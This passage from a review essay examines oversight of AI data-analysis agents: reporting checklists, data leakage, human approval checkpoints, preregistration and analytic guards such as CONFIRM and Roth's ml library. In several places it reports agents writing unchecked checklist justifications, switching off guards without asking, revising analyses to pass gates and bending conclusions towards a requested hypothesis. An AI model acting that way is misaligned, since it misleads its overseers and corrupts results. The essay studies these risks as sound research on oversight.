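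Unverified promises have much less effect. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request. When researchers asked for the data, they did not get it for 93% of the papers. A checklist item that only requires a statement could fail in the same way.

Many authors also don't use existing checklists. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) examined 53 studies of models that predict how ill a COVID-19 patient will become. Sixteen reported following TRIPOD, the 2015 predecessor of TRIPOD+AI, and only seven included a completed checklist. Studies with conventional models met 38.1% of TRIPOD's items on average, and those with machine learning met 28.4% of TRIPOD+AI's. All 53 studies were published before TRIPOD+AI, so these results don't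 measure its effect. The two percentages also come from different checklists, so the gap between them may not mean that the machine learning studies were reported less well.

None of these studies measured whether a checklist made analyses more accurate. A case from psychiatry shows why better reporting may not be enough. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) re-examined a meta-analysis of models that predict whether a depression treatment will work. The meta-analysis had found that models based on brain scans did better than those based on clinical data such as symptoms. In at least 20 of the brain-scan studies (45%) and five of the clinical ones (38%), the published text described apparent leakage. Researchers in these studies had used all patients' data to pick variables that differed between those who responded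 to treatment and those who did not, then tested their models on the same patients.

So the authors had reported the flaw, and the papers had still passed peer review and entered the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis measured performance by the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio. This ratio compares the odds that a model predicts success for a patient who responds with the odds that it does so for one who does not. The last two columns convert it to the accuracy of a model that is equally good at recognising both groups:

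| Models | Log odds ratio, all studies | After exclusions | Accuracy, all studies | After exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 2.53 | 2.02 | 78% | 73% |
| Clinical data | 1.62 | 1.32 | 69% | 66% |

The advantage of brain scans shrank from 0.91 to 0.70 on the logarithmic scale and was only just significant (p = 0.04). Van de Mortel and van Wingen describe it as much smaller and less certain. "Less certain" is more accurate than "much smaller", since about three quarters of the advantage remained. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the excluded studies may also have differed in other ways.

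Van de Mortel and van Wingen recommend that meta-analysts assess studies with REFORMS and PROBAST+AI. They did not test whether this would have caught the leaks, but it plausibly would have, because the evidence was in the text and PROBAST+AI has a question on exactly this point. A model could screen papers for such passages at little cost. It could not find leaks that a paper does not describe, such as those in the civil war papers.

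Checklists can be filled in without doing the checks, and data agents make this weakness worse. A researcher who has to justify a claim that no test data leaked may stop and look at the code, but an agent can write a convincing justification for all 32 items of REFORMS in seconds, whether or not it has looked. A harness could therefore require each answer to cite a step in the run record, and reject any answer whose step doesn't exist or contradicts it.

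Outsiders often can't verify such answers because the data are private. *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models* raises this problem for information sheets that authors complete themselves, and suggests having a colleague read the code or repeat the analysis on synthetic data. The organisation that holds the data could also run the code checks with an agent and publish the results next to the checklist, without releasing any patient records.

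## Human approval of analytic decisions

Checklists leave some questions to a person, such as why a blood test is missing. At a human checkpoint, the harness pauses the agent until someone has reviewed its proposal and responded. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common types of checkpoint. In the first, a person approves an action before the agent takes it. In the second, a person reviews the result before the agent goes on. In the third, the agent works alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, makes it stop and ask.

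### What the approver needs to see

An agent often makes a choice in the middle of a long chain of reasoning. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that nobody can judge such a choice independently without first identifying the alternatives and the criterion for choosing. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent proposing to remove records should explain why, which data the step affects and how it may influence later results. A useful decision record includes all of this information and identifies anything that cannot be undone.

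Suppose the retailer tests its discount in a randomised experiment with 5,000 customers in each group. The outcome is whether a customer buys again within 90 days, and it is missing for 1,200 of the 10,000 customers. The agent might ask, "Remove 1,200 rows (12%) with missing values and continue?" Most people would probably agree, since removing incomplete rows is routine. A decision record for the same step could look like this:

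| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | How to treat 1,200 customers with no recorded outcome: 900 in the discount group (18%) and 300 in the other (6%) |
| Alternatives | Delete them, count them as not buying again, or look up their orders in the payment system |
| Reason | The agent proposes deletion because the test needs an outcome in every row. It found no explanation for the gaps |
| Effect on the result | Deletion: the discount raises repeat purchases by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.1 to 4.9). Counting them as not buying again: it lowers them by 0.8 points (−2.5 to 0.9). Looking them up: unknown |
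| What nobody can undo | The agent works on a copy, so the rows are safe. But an approver who has seen these results can no longer choose without knowing them |

The retailer may know that the system clears this field when a customer closes an account. Those customers did not buy again, so the second option is right and the discount has no clear effect. The bare request gives the approver no reason to look into this.

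The results field also creates a risk, because an approver who wants the discount to work can pick deletion. The harness could show only the gap between the two options' results (3.8 points) until the approver has chosen, then print both results in the final report.

### Before the results, at each phase or at the end

If a person approves the plan before anyone has seen the outcomes, the results can't influence the choice of analysis. The person also has to read the plan only once. But the plan may not cover surprises such as missing outcomes, and the agent's code may depart from it.

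With approval at each phase, a person can deal with surprises as they arise. AutoKaggle, for example, lets a user edit the plan for each phase. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes two early designs of this kind. One showed the user editable assumptions and code at every step, and the other divided the whole task into editable assumptions, an editable plan and the code. The drawback of approving each phase is that the approver has more to read and, in later phases, already knows some results.

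Phase approval matters most when something fails. *NORA* (2026), which describes a research agent for spatial data, warns that an agent that can't get a dataset may switch to another source, change its method or even reframe the question. Someone then has to decide whether the new approach is valid, because the original approval didn't cover it.

Approval of the final report comes too late to prevent most errors, and a polished report can make them harder to notice. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who tells an AI to "run a diff-in-diff", a method that estimates an effect by comparing how two groups change over time. The AI returns a coefficient, p-values and a chart whether or not the data support a causal claim. A board that reads the report cannot tell whether the analysis is valid.

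*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) compared seven levels of human involvement in a 23-stage research system on ten machine-learning topics. Human input at a few important decisions, such as the hypotheses and the experimental design, gave better results than full autonomy or approval at every stage. People also contributed ideas at these decisions, which may explain part of the benefit. The comparison measured the overall quality of the papers the system produced, not how many wrong numbers people kept out of them.

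### Which stages of a clinical analysis needed an expert

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, examined an agent's work stage by stage. They used the public data and code of an earlier study of injections for an eye disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked in three modes, from an ordinary chat to largely independent work on a computer. It proposed research questions in nine runs, wrote and carried out a plan in another nine, and followed a plan from the researchers in nine more.

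| Stage | Result | What an expert needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 18 questions, with average ratings of 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty | Whether the data can answer them |
| Analysis plan | All nine plans named the right main methods | Vague wording, such as a variable that "may be used" |
| Code | 17 of 18 runs finished, many with the wrong patients or variables | Who is included, the model's formula and the number of rows |
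| Text of the results | Matched the logs in nearly all runs | Units, and whether the text describes the code supplied with it |
| Narrative summary | 8 of 17 satisfactory, 7 with minor issues, 2 with serious errors | Whether the direction of each effect makes medical sense |

Most of the serious errors began in the code. When the agent followed its own plan, seven of nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978 for the first outcome. Wu and colleagues trace this to a strict inequality, such as requiring "more than" a limit instead of "at least". The error was the same in every repetition of the chat and coding modes, so running the agent again would have seemed to confirm the wrong number. With the researchers' plan, which stated the criteria explicitly, seven of the eight runs that finished analysed the right number of eyes.

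In their plan, the researchers also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why, but the agent included it. In the original analysis, each additional five letters a patient could read on an eye chart at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43%. In four of the eight finished runs, the increase was only 22 to 26%.

One run divided the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance (roughly the share of pairs of eyes it ranks in the right order) from 0.749 to 0.867. Someone who read only the output would have thought the model was better.

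Approving the plan would not have prevented these errors. Two of the best plans led to some of the worst code, and the least specific plan led to an analysis with the right number of eyes and nearly the right effect of starting vision. Nine plans are too few to show a general pattern, but an approver has to compare the plan with the formula in the code. Checking the headline figures would not have helped either, because the median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years regardless of the other errors.

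People can also improve an analysis by adding requirements before the run. None of the original runs included tests of the model's assumptions. When the researchers asked for such tests, 17 of 18 runs included them.

The study covers one model, since superseded, and one dataset that people had already cleaned. The original analysis is also an imperfect standard, because it violates some of its own assumptions and ignores that two eyes can belong to the same patient. Wu and colleagues warn of a "verification time-tax" from checking code line by line but did not measure how long the checking took.

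### Problems the agent does not report

A person can't decide about a problem the agent never mentions. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, gave agents data with hidden problems, such as unconverted units or a list of companies that omits those that failed. They scored the correctness of the data separately from whether the agent reported the problems.

In an ordinary harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 74% of the relevant problems. This rose to 90% when the harness added a planning step at the start and a check with possible retries at the end. On tasks whose prompts gave no hint of the problems, the rate rose from 57% to 74%. The agent's average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90, but the retries contributed only 6% of that gain. Most of it came from the planning step and more tolerant handling of the answer's format. Two weaker models did not benefit.

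Asking early helps, but about a quarter of the problems without a hint still went unreported. Some kinds were almost never reported. In the ordinary harness, Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Sonnet 4.6 together missed only one of 38 unit problems, but they missed 36 of 37 cases in which the documentation didn't match the file's format. (The scoring program searched for keywords, so it may have missed a few unusually worded warnings.) A harness that consults a person only when the agent reports a doubt would let nearly all such mismatches through. A program that compares each file with its documentation would be a better trigger for consulting a person.

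### What people catch

Early research on how people verify AI-assisted analyses was mostly observational. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) found that analysts often relied on quick sanity checks of the data. It recommends telling analysts which tables and charts the AI produced, because a chart drawn from faulty intermediate data can't confirm the result.

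Three later projects measured errors, time and confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a silent defect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking a web-browsing agent and tested a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the MUSE study, 15 people supervised agents that built predictive models. They saw raw logs, layered summaries, or MUSE, which also lets the user question and revise individual steps.

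| Study | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects | 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect, 5.8 when they missed it | 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of misses |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, new display | No meaningful improvement | Faster at finding errors | Higher when people missed errors |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 of 10 tasks correct with raw logs, 9 of 10 with summaries, 9 of 10 with MUSE | 26, 19 and 17 minutes per task | Highest with MUSE |

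Confidence is thus a poor sign that a check worked, and extra effort does not guarantee a useful check. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, but in only 35 did a targeted check produce evidence that could expose the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. They did not check more often in the second round, but their checks were better targeted.

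The success rates in the MUSE study partly measure speed, because all seven failed tasks ran to the 30-minute limit. How users responded to warnings is more informative about silent errors. MUSE users fixed an average of 2.8 warnings, compared with 0.8 for people with layered summaries. They mostly acted on warnings with an obvious fix, such as a model evaluated on a single split. They seldom acted on warnings about what a column means, although unverified assumptions about the data's structure made up 56% of all warnings. A person's knowledge would help most in those cases.

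### Habit, expertise and the agent's own summary

People who see an agent succeed repeatedly may start to approve its work out of habit. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly.

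The usual reply is to ask for approval less often. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) argues that human approval belongs at irreversible steps. This makes sense for deleting files or spending money, but it would miss many decisions that change an analysis, including the removal of the 1,200 customers, because they are easy to reverse. A better criterion for data analysis is whether reasonable alternatives lead to different conclusions.

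*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) shows how to find such decisions. The study ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, each with a fixed question and quantity to estimate. In the data on television news and political views, even the direction of the effect varied among runs that passed an AI audit. The runs differed in the number of control variables, the regression method, the standard errors and whether they pooled several years. A harness could run the main alternatives for each choice and consult a person only where the conclusion changes. This takes more computing time, and the report would have to include every alternative so that no one could use the extra runs to select a preferred result.

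AutoResearchClaw has a mode that learns to pause for approval more often at stages where the researcher has overridden it and less often at stages where the researcher usually agrees. This saves time if the researcher reviews decisions carefully, but if they approve out of habit, the system will pause less often at stages that were never carefully reviewed.

The amount of human review needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

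Lack of expertise is harder to solve. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Posit says in *Databot is not a flotation device* that users need domain knowledge, statistical skill and coding ability to check the work of its data analysis agent. Few people have all three, so a harness could send each decision to the person who can judge it. For example, a manager may know why customers close their accounts, while a statistician can check a model's formula. Posit also has its agents consult the user more often in exploratory work than in coding tasks with a clear goal.

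An approver who sees only the agent's summary may also miss errors that the summary leaves out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In their second study, which compared three designs, participants found errors least often when shown a flowchart of that process. In an earlier task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

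A program can fill in much of a decision record from the data and the code, including row counts and the results under each alternative. The agent would then supply only the reason for the decision. Even an accurate record can describe a faulty analysis, as in the eye study, so the approver also needs to see the model's formula and the selection rules next to the approved plan.

*MatHarness* (2026) presents an agent for materials science. In its case study, people gave nine approvals on decisions such as which proposal to pursue. The system stored these approvals in the same history as the agent's own choices, so later readers can trace a conclusion back to both.

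### Preregistration when an analysis can run again

Preregistration is a public, dated commitment to a hypothesis and an analysis plan. It is meant to prevent p-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that this protection depends on the data not existing yet. If the data are already on the agent's disk, the agent can run 50 analyses overnight, and someone who has seen the results can register the best one in the morning with an accurate date.

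Instructions can also steer such a search. When Bertran and colleagues told their AI analysts to look for support for the hypothesis, the share of analysts that found support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than when the instructions described the hypothesis as implausible. A person who approves a registered plan would therefore also need a log of every earlier run on the same data.

Thomas and colleagues propose a remedy for studies in which a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts:

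1. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and statistical tests using current models.
2. The researcher preregisters all of these, with precise rules for which future models are eligible.
3. The researcher waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. The researcher runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

A researcher can't tune prompts to a model that doesn't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks without a real effect. The models had to detect AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, and judge which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the second day was lower about half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of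 44 (73%) for the diaries. In their own preregistered experiment, seven configurations had produced a false effect on the model before the registration, and six of them did not produce one on the next model.

In the published results for the diary task, a configuration that had produced a false effect on one model did so again on the next in 27% of cases, compared with a rate of 24% across all models and configurations. Choosing such a configuration in advance therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage. In the review task, the figures were 26% and 12%, so some configurations did carry over to the next model.

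The diary test also counted a false effect when as few as 53 of 100 answers favoured the second day. At least that many would do so about 31% of the time if each answer were a coin toss. Many of these false effects may therefore have been luck, so the test provides less evidence about prompts that push models strongly towards one answer.

The delay is short, with a median of about ten days between a random date and the next eligible release. In simulations with real effects, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did. Waiting for a new model without committing to a plan first would not work, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false effect. A researcher could also register many plans in secret and publish only the successful one. Registries make this harder by blocking near-duplicates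 or by making every registration public after a set period.

The method doesn't help with an ordinary table, such as the retailer's orders, because a new model that runs the registered test on the same rows will get the same p-value. The plan for such a table has to commit to running the test on data that neither the agent nor the researcher has analysed, such as reserved rows or next quarter's sales.

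## When rules block valid analyses

Roth's ml library allows only one final test per test set, which can block a valid comparison of two models. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a new risk score predicts deaths better than the old one. Its statisticians finalize both scores and write down how they will compare them before applying both to the same test patients. If both scores are models in the library, the comparison stops with an error after the first score is tested.

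This is a valid non-standard analysis: it breaks a guard's rule without causing the problem the rule is meant to prevent. The guard allows only one final test because an analyst who sees several test scores can pick a model that scored well by chance. The hospital's statisticians made all their choices before they saw any scores, so the error is a false alarm.

### Six hard cases

#### An old and a new clinical score

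Suppose the hospital has 1,000 test patients. The old score classifies 800 of them correctly and the new one 830. The two scores classify 90 patients differently, and the new score is correct for 60 of these. The improvement is 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.9. To follow the rule, the hospital could test each score on a separate half of the patients. With the same accuracies, the interval would run from −1.8 to 7.8, and the improvement would no longer be clear.

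The rule is at fault here. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes an application for statistical analysis, makes the same argument about comparing a chosen model with a benchmark. If the analyst chose the model using only the training data, comparing the two on the test set is a valid test of one hypothesis specified in advance.

Testing even a larger number of models can be acceptable if the analyst corrects for it. The analysis is at fault only if someone tries many versions and reports the best one uncorrected. According to *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019), the usual advice in medicine and machine learning has been to test a single final model. *Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (2021) gives an example with 25 risk models and 190 people. After correction, four models met the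 required minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) cites a finding by Westphal and Brannath that taking several models to the final test can increase power and lead to a better final model, despite the correction.

#### A fixed unit conversion

A laboratory converts blood glucose from mmol/L to mg/dL by multiplying every value by 18. Doing this before splitting the data into training and test sets breaks the rule "split before preprocessing". But each new value depends only on the old value in the same row, so no information passes from the test rows to the training rows, and blocking the step is a mistake. Blocking it would be justified if the agent didn't know the units and chose the conversion that gave the best predictions, because that choice would use the outcome.

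#### Leave-one-out validation with 25 patients

With 25 patients, ml's default split leaves 15 for training, five for validation and five for the final test, so test accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%. Leave-one-out validation instead trains the model 25 times, each time on 24 patients, and predicts the remaining one, so no prediction comes from a model trained on that patient. If the analyst fixed the model beforehand, this analysis is valid, and a rule that requires a separate test set would wrongly block it.

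However, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) prove in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that pooling the predictions from leave-one-out cross-validation into one score introduces a bias. Suppose ten of the 25 patients responded to a treatment. If the analyst leaves out a responder, 37.5% of the other 24 are responders, compared with 41.7% if the analyst leaves out a non-responder. Many models make predictions close to the average of their training data, so they give responders slightly lower scores than non-responders.

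In their 2024 preprint, Austin and colleagues tested this on pure noise, where the AUC should be 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, and a dummy model that predicted the negative of the training average scored a perfect 1. Their correction removes one random patient of the opposite class from each training set, so that all the training sets have the same average.

The bias usually makes real models look worse, so it is more likely to hide a useful model than to make a useless one look useful. Even without the bias, 20 correct predictions out of 25 would give a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about 59 to 93%.

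#### Data that arrive continuously

A shop's model predicts whether each new customer will return within 90 days. Once the outcome is known, the customer's record becomes training data. Each record is used first for testing and then for training, which breaks the rule that test rows never enter training. The evaluation is still valid because the model predicts each outcome before training on it.

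The rule is meant for a complete table that an analyst splits once, so neither it nor the analysis is at fault. A guard for a stream of data should check dates instead. Roth describes a faulty pipeline that differs from this analysis only in the order of its steps. It retrains every month on all the data, including the month it is about to score.

#### A Bayesian analysis without a p-value

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible different effects were beforehand. The result is a probability for the effect itself, such as a 97% probability that a new treatment is better. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides which findings of brain imaging agents may go into a report. The system requires a p-value for every claim about a single measurement, so it cannot accept a Bayesian probability instead.

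The analysis may be sound, but the p-value rule is there to limit false findings, and a 97% probability doesn't automatically do that. If the prior treats all effect sizes as equally plausible, a treatment with no effect will still reach 97% in about 3% of studies, so 1,000 such studies would produce about 30 false findings.

Neither side is wrong, and the two can be reconciled. A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. If the analyst fixes the prior in advance and the no-effect hypothesis fully determines the distribution of the data, the Bayes factor is an e-value and could be used in an error budget based on e-values.

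#### Exploration reported as exploration

An agent compares how 200 customer groups respond to a discount and lists the ten with the largest differences. It states that it tried 200, warns that the differences are probably exaggerated and recommends testing the ten on new data. A strict error budget might block the whole list, since such budgets also reject many real effects. The budget is meant to keep readers from mistaking chance for established fact. The list doesn't encourage that mistake, so a rule that blocks it is flawed. A second agent would introduce an error if it later wrote that "ten groups respond to the discount", because the differences haven't been confirmed on new data.

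### Does ml reject any valid workflow?

Roth states that ml rejects no valid workflow within its scope. The scope is supervised learning on a complete dataset available when the analyst splits it. It excludes, among other things, data that arrive in increments and datasets too small to divide meaningfully.

| Case | In scope? | What ml does |
|---|---|---|
| Planned comparison of two fitted scores | Yes | Rejects the second `assess` |
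| Unit conversion before the split | Yes | Accepts it |
| The same conversion after the split | Yes | Rejects the changed table in `fit`, according to the written rules |
| Leave-one-out with 25 patients | Borderline | Should return the pooled estimate |
| Continuous data | No | Refuses to train on test rows |
| Bayesian prediction model | Yes | Has no rule about p-values |
| Exploration | Yes | Allows it on the training and validation parts |

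The planned comparison contradicts Roth's statement if "valid" means statistically sound. Roth defines a valid workflow as one in which each step accepts the output of the step before and every guard passes. By that definition the statement is true, but it would be true of any library, however strict. Roth thinks analysts should compare models on the validation part, but if the hospital used that part to tune the new score, the comparison would favour the new score.

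Converting units after the split is a second, less certain counterexample. Changing a column changes the table's fingerprint, so `fit` no longer recognises the table. The R version also checks a tag attached to the table and may accept the converted table.

The hospital could still get its result by calling the unguarded `predict` for both scores and comparing them in ordinary code. The R version also has a function, `ml_validate`, that compares a model with a baseline on the test set without going through the guard on `assess` (Roth (2026), *Supervised Learning with Mandatory Splits and Seeds*). The manual mentions no limit on repeated calls, so the function may also let an agent check many models against the test set.

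#### Advice by sample size

| Rows | Roth's advice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | ml does not apply. Use exact tests, Bayesian methods or case studies |
| 10 to 29 | Leave-one-out validation with one model, and report the very large uncertainty |
| 30 to 199 | Cross-validation with one to three models, without screening many algorithms |
| 200 to 999 | Screening, tuning and a final test set |
| 1,000 or more | All strategies |

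Roth's advice for 25 patients therefore agrees with the verdict above. According to the paper, the test part is then empty and `assess` returns the leave-one-out estimate. But the paper's formal specification still requires a test part for `assess`, and the R manual describes no leave-one-out mode, so it is unclear whether this works in practice.

Roth adds that the number of rows matters less than the number of events per predictor. Logistic regression needs roughly 10 to 20 events for each predictor, and more flexible methods may need over ten times as many. A table of 1,000 patients with ten deaths is in the largest size group but supports one predictor at most. The default split would put about two deaths in the test set.

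### How often guards block sound work

*CONFIRM* comes closest to measuring this. A language model writes an analysis plan, a program locks it before reading any outcomes, and fixed code runs the analysis. A claim then has to pass up to five gates:

- The effect remains significant after correction for every test the agent tried.
- The analysis adjusts for any measured difference in site, scanner or software between the groups.
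- The sample is large enough to detect a modest effect.
- At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree.
- The effect appears again in every replication dataset.

Wei and colleagues tested the system on 51 claims that the scientific literature supports. The system withheld 59% of them under the strictest standard, which requires a claim to pass all five gates. Of the withheld claims, 87% failed to replicate in a separate group of participants.

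Those claims may be false, in which case the system was right to withhold them, but real effects can also fail to replicate. If each of two replication datasets has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only 64% of real effects will appear in both. The false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from a few percent to 59%.

A second experiment suggests that the strictest standard withholds some claims about real effects. An agent wrote and ran 289 plans, and the standard withheld 74% of the resulting claims. When Wei and colleagues tested the claims on held-out participants, 15% of the withheld claims passed the replication gate, compared with 63% of the confirmed ones. Some of the 15% were probably real effects, although an effect caused by a difference between scanners can also replicate.

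The benefit of the gates is clearer. Wei and colleagues also built 150 deliberately flawed claims, and the strictest standard accepted none. Four simpler methods accepted 23 to 38%, and two that relied on language models passed most of the claims in which site and diagnosis were mixed up, even though they had the evidence. But each flaw broke a requirement that a gate checks, so the test doesn't measure how well the gates handle other flaws.

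Other guards have been tested more narrowly. In a test on artificial data, *DSFlow* overrode two of 20 sound regression plans. The leakage detector by Yang and colleagues found 67.8% of the leaks in their evaluation, and 97.6% of its warnings were correct, although some kinds of leak it reports do little harm. No published study seems to have measured how often people or agents override an analytic guard in real use, or how many of those overrides are justified.

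### Why false alarms happen

Many guards check an operation because they can't check its purpose. A library can count calls to `assess`, but it doesn't record whether the analyst used one score to choose the next model. CONFIRM's confound gate tests whether the scanner differs between the groups, but not whether it affects the measurement. The scanner distorts the result only if both are true. Rules about the order of steps can have the same problem. In experiments by Tsymbalov and colleagues, a fixed order led to far more invalid runs than a flexible one, although the finished models were equally good.

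Thresholds are another cause, especially if developers set them on easy cases or by convention. When its cutoffs were a quarter lower, DSFlow overrode every sound regression plan. By default, CONFIRM's power gate checks whether a study could detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting it takes about 175 people per group, assuming two equal groups and a single test. A difference of 0.5 would take 64 per group, and one of 0.1 would take about 1,570. When Wei and colleagues varied this setting from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of single-measure claims that passed the gate ranged from 17 to 99%. None of the claims in their benchmark had an effect size established in the literature, so the researchers had little basis for choosing a value.

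Some rules also flag data that is normal in its field. The R version of ml has an optional data check that flags an outcome if one class makes up less than 5% of the rows, and users can set it to stop with an error. With that setting, a study of a disease that affects 2% of patients would fail every time. The check also flags columns that are more than half empty, which is normal for a follow-up test that doctors order only for some patients.

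### Exceptions and their risks

An off switch is the simplest remedy. Roth compares ml's switch to a marked unsafe block in a programming language, which reviewers can find later. In the R version, one command sets the guards to "strict", "warn" or "off" for the whole package, so the hospital would have to disable every guard to make one comparison. The command has no field for recording a reason, and the manual doesn't mention a log.

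The main risk is that the exception becomes routine. After a few false alarms, an analyst may put the command at the top of every script, and an agent can write that line without asking anyone. A safer switch would suspend the rule for a single call, restore it automatically and record the exception in a log that the agent can't edit. The harness could also require a person's permission.

A written reason makes the exception easier to judge, but a language model can produce a convincing reason for any exception, so the reason should include a fact that a program can check. For the hospital, this could be a fingerprint of each score, dated before anyone opened the test data. Similarly, when CONFIRM audits another agent's work, it requires the plan to have a timestamp from before the results.

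Warnings suit steps that rarely do harm, such as normalising before the split. They let valid work continue, but people may not read them, particularly if an agent runs overnight. They are also too weak for some errors. For example, once an agent has seen a test score, a warning can't undo the score's effect on the agent's next choice.

CONFIRM handles exploration by having researchers choose one of three reporting standards before they see results. "Screen" requires only the correction for multiple tests and the confound gate. "Replicate" adds the replication gate, and "Full" requires all five gates. Only claims that pass Full may be called "confirmed". Screen accepted 55% of the literature-supported claims and Full accepted 41%, so a separate mode for exploring does keep some findings that Full would reject. However, someone summarising the report could omit the label. A researcher whose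 claim fails Full could also present the study as exploratory afterwards, unless the log records the original choice.

Rules written for a specific field can avoid false alarms caused by ignorance of that field. Wei and colleagues suggest gates for batch effects in genomics, selection bias in epidemiology and invalid instrumental variables in econometrics. But experts have to write and update these rules, and the rules can preserve a field's bad habits. An agent allowed to choose which field's rules apply can also pick the most lenient ones.

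#### Meeting the letter of the rule

Whichever remedy a developer picks, an agent may learn to pass the check without fixing the analysis. CONFIRM provides some evidence on this. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the withheld claims and let it revise the analyses over three rounds, with different kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Revisions that passed all gates | Share supported on held-back data |
|---|---|---|
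| Only that the claim failed | 49 | 7% |
| The model's own critique | 54 | 9% |
| Which gates failed | 70 | 17% |

Even with the best feedback, about five in six of the revisions tested on held-back data were not supported by it. Gaming doesn't explain all of these failures, since only 25% of the claims that passed at the first attempt passed all the gates again on held-back data. Details about the failed gates seem to have helped the model find better analyses. In one case, the system withheld the claim that the brain's ventricles are larger in older people, because the version of the software that processed the scans varied with age. After the model added the software version to the analysis, the claim passed on both sets of data.

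The result also depends on strict limits, without which an agent would have much easier ways to pass the gates. A program rejected any revision that changed the question, the predicted direction or the gates' thresholds, or that dropped a variable from the adjustment. It counted every attempt in the correction for multiple tests.

### Does one enforced path hide real uncertainty?

If a guard allows only one method, every analyst gets the same answer, and the agreement can be mistaken for certainty. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran and colleagues describe a study in which 29 teams of human analysts used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. A rule that enforced any one team's method would have hidden that disagreement.

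AI analysts vary in the same way. In Bertran and colleagues' study, 67% of the automated analyses passed an AI audit, and those still disagreed with one another. When the agents received one human team's documented method for the red card data, their estimates clustered around that team's result. This shows that the method was documented well enough for others to follow, but it doesn't show that the method was better than those of the other 28 teams. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can differ even between runs with identical settings, and recommends running an analysis many times with models from at least two providers.

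It matters which part of the analysis a rule fixes. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had studied. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tested almost three times as many specifications as Codex. The agents' estimates were mostly similar to those of the human teams.

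Alizadeh and colleagues then instructed the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, mainly because it left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. A harness could prevent this by fixing that rule in advance (for example, four of six estimates must be negative and significant) while still letting the agent choose its methods.

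This would not always be enough. In two of Bertran and colleagues' three datasets, similar instructions also led to lower p-values, so the agents had changed the analyses themselves. The evidence on milder influences is mixed. Alizadeh and colleagues found that giving an agent a prior opinion changed its methods but not its overall estimates or verdicts. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, however, found that agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions.

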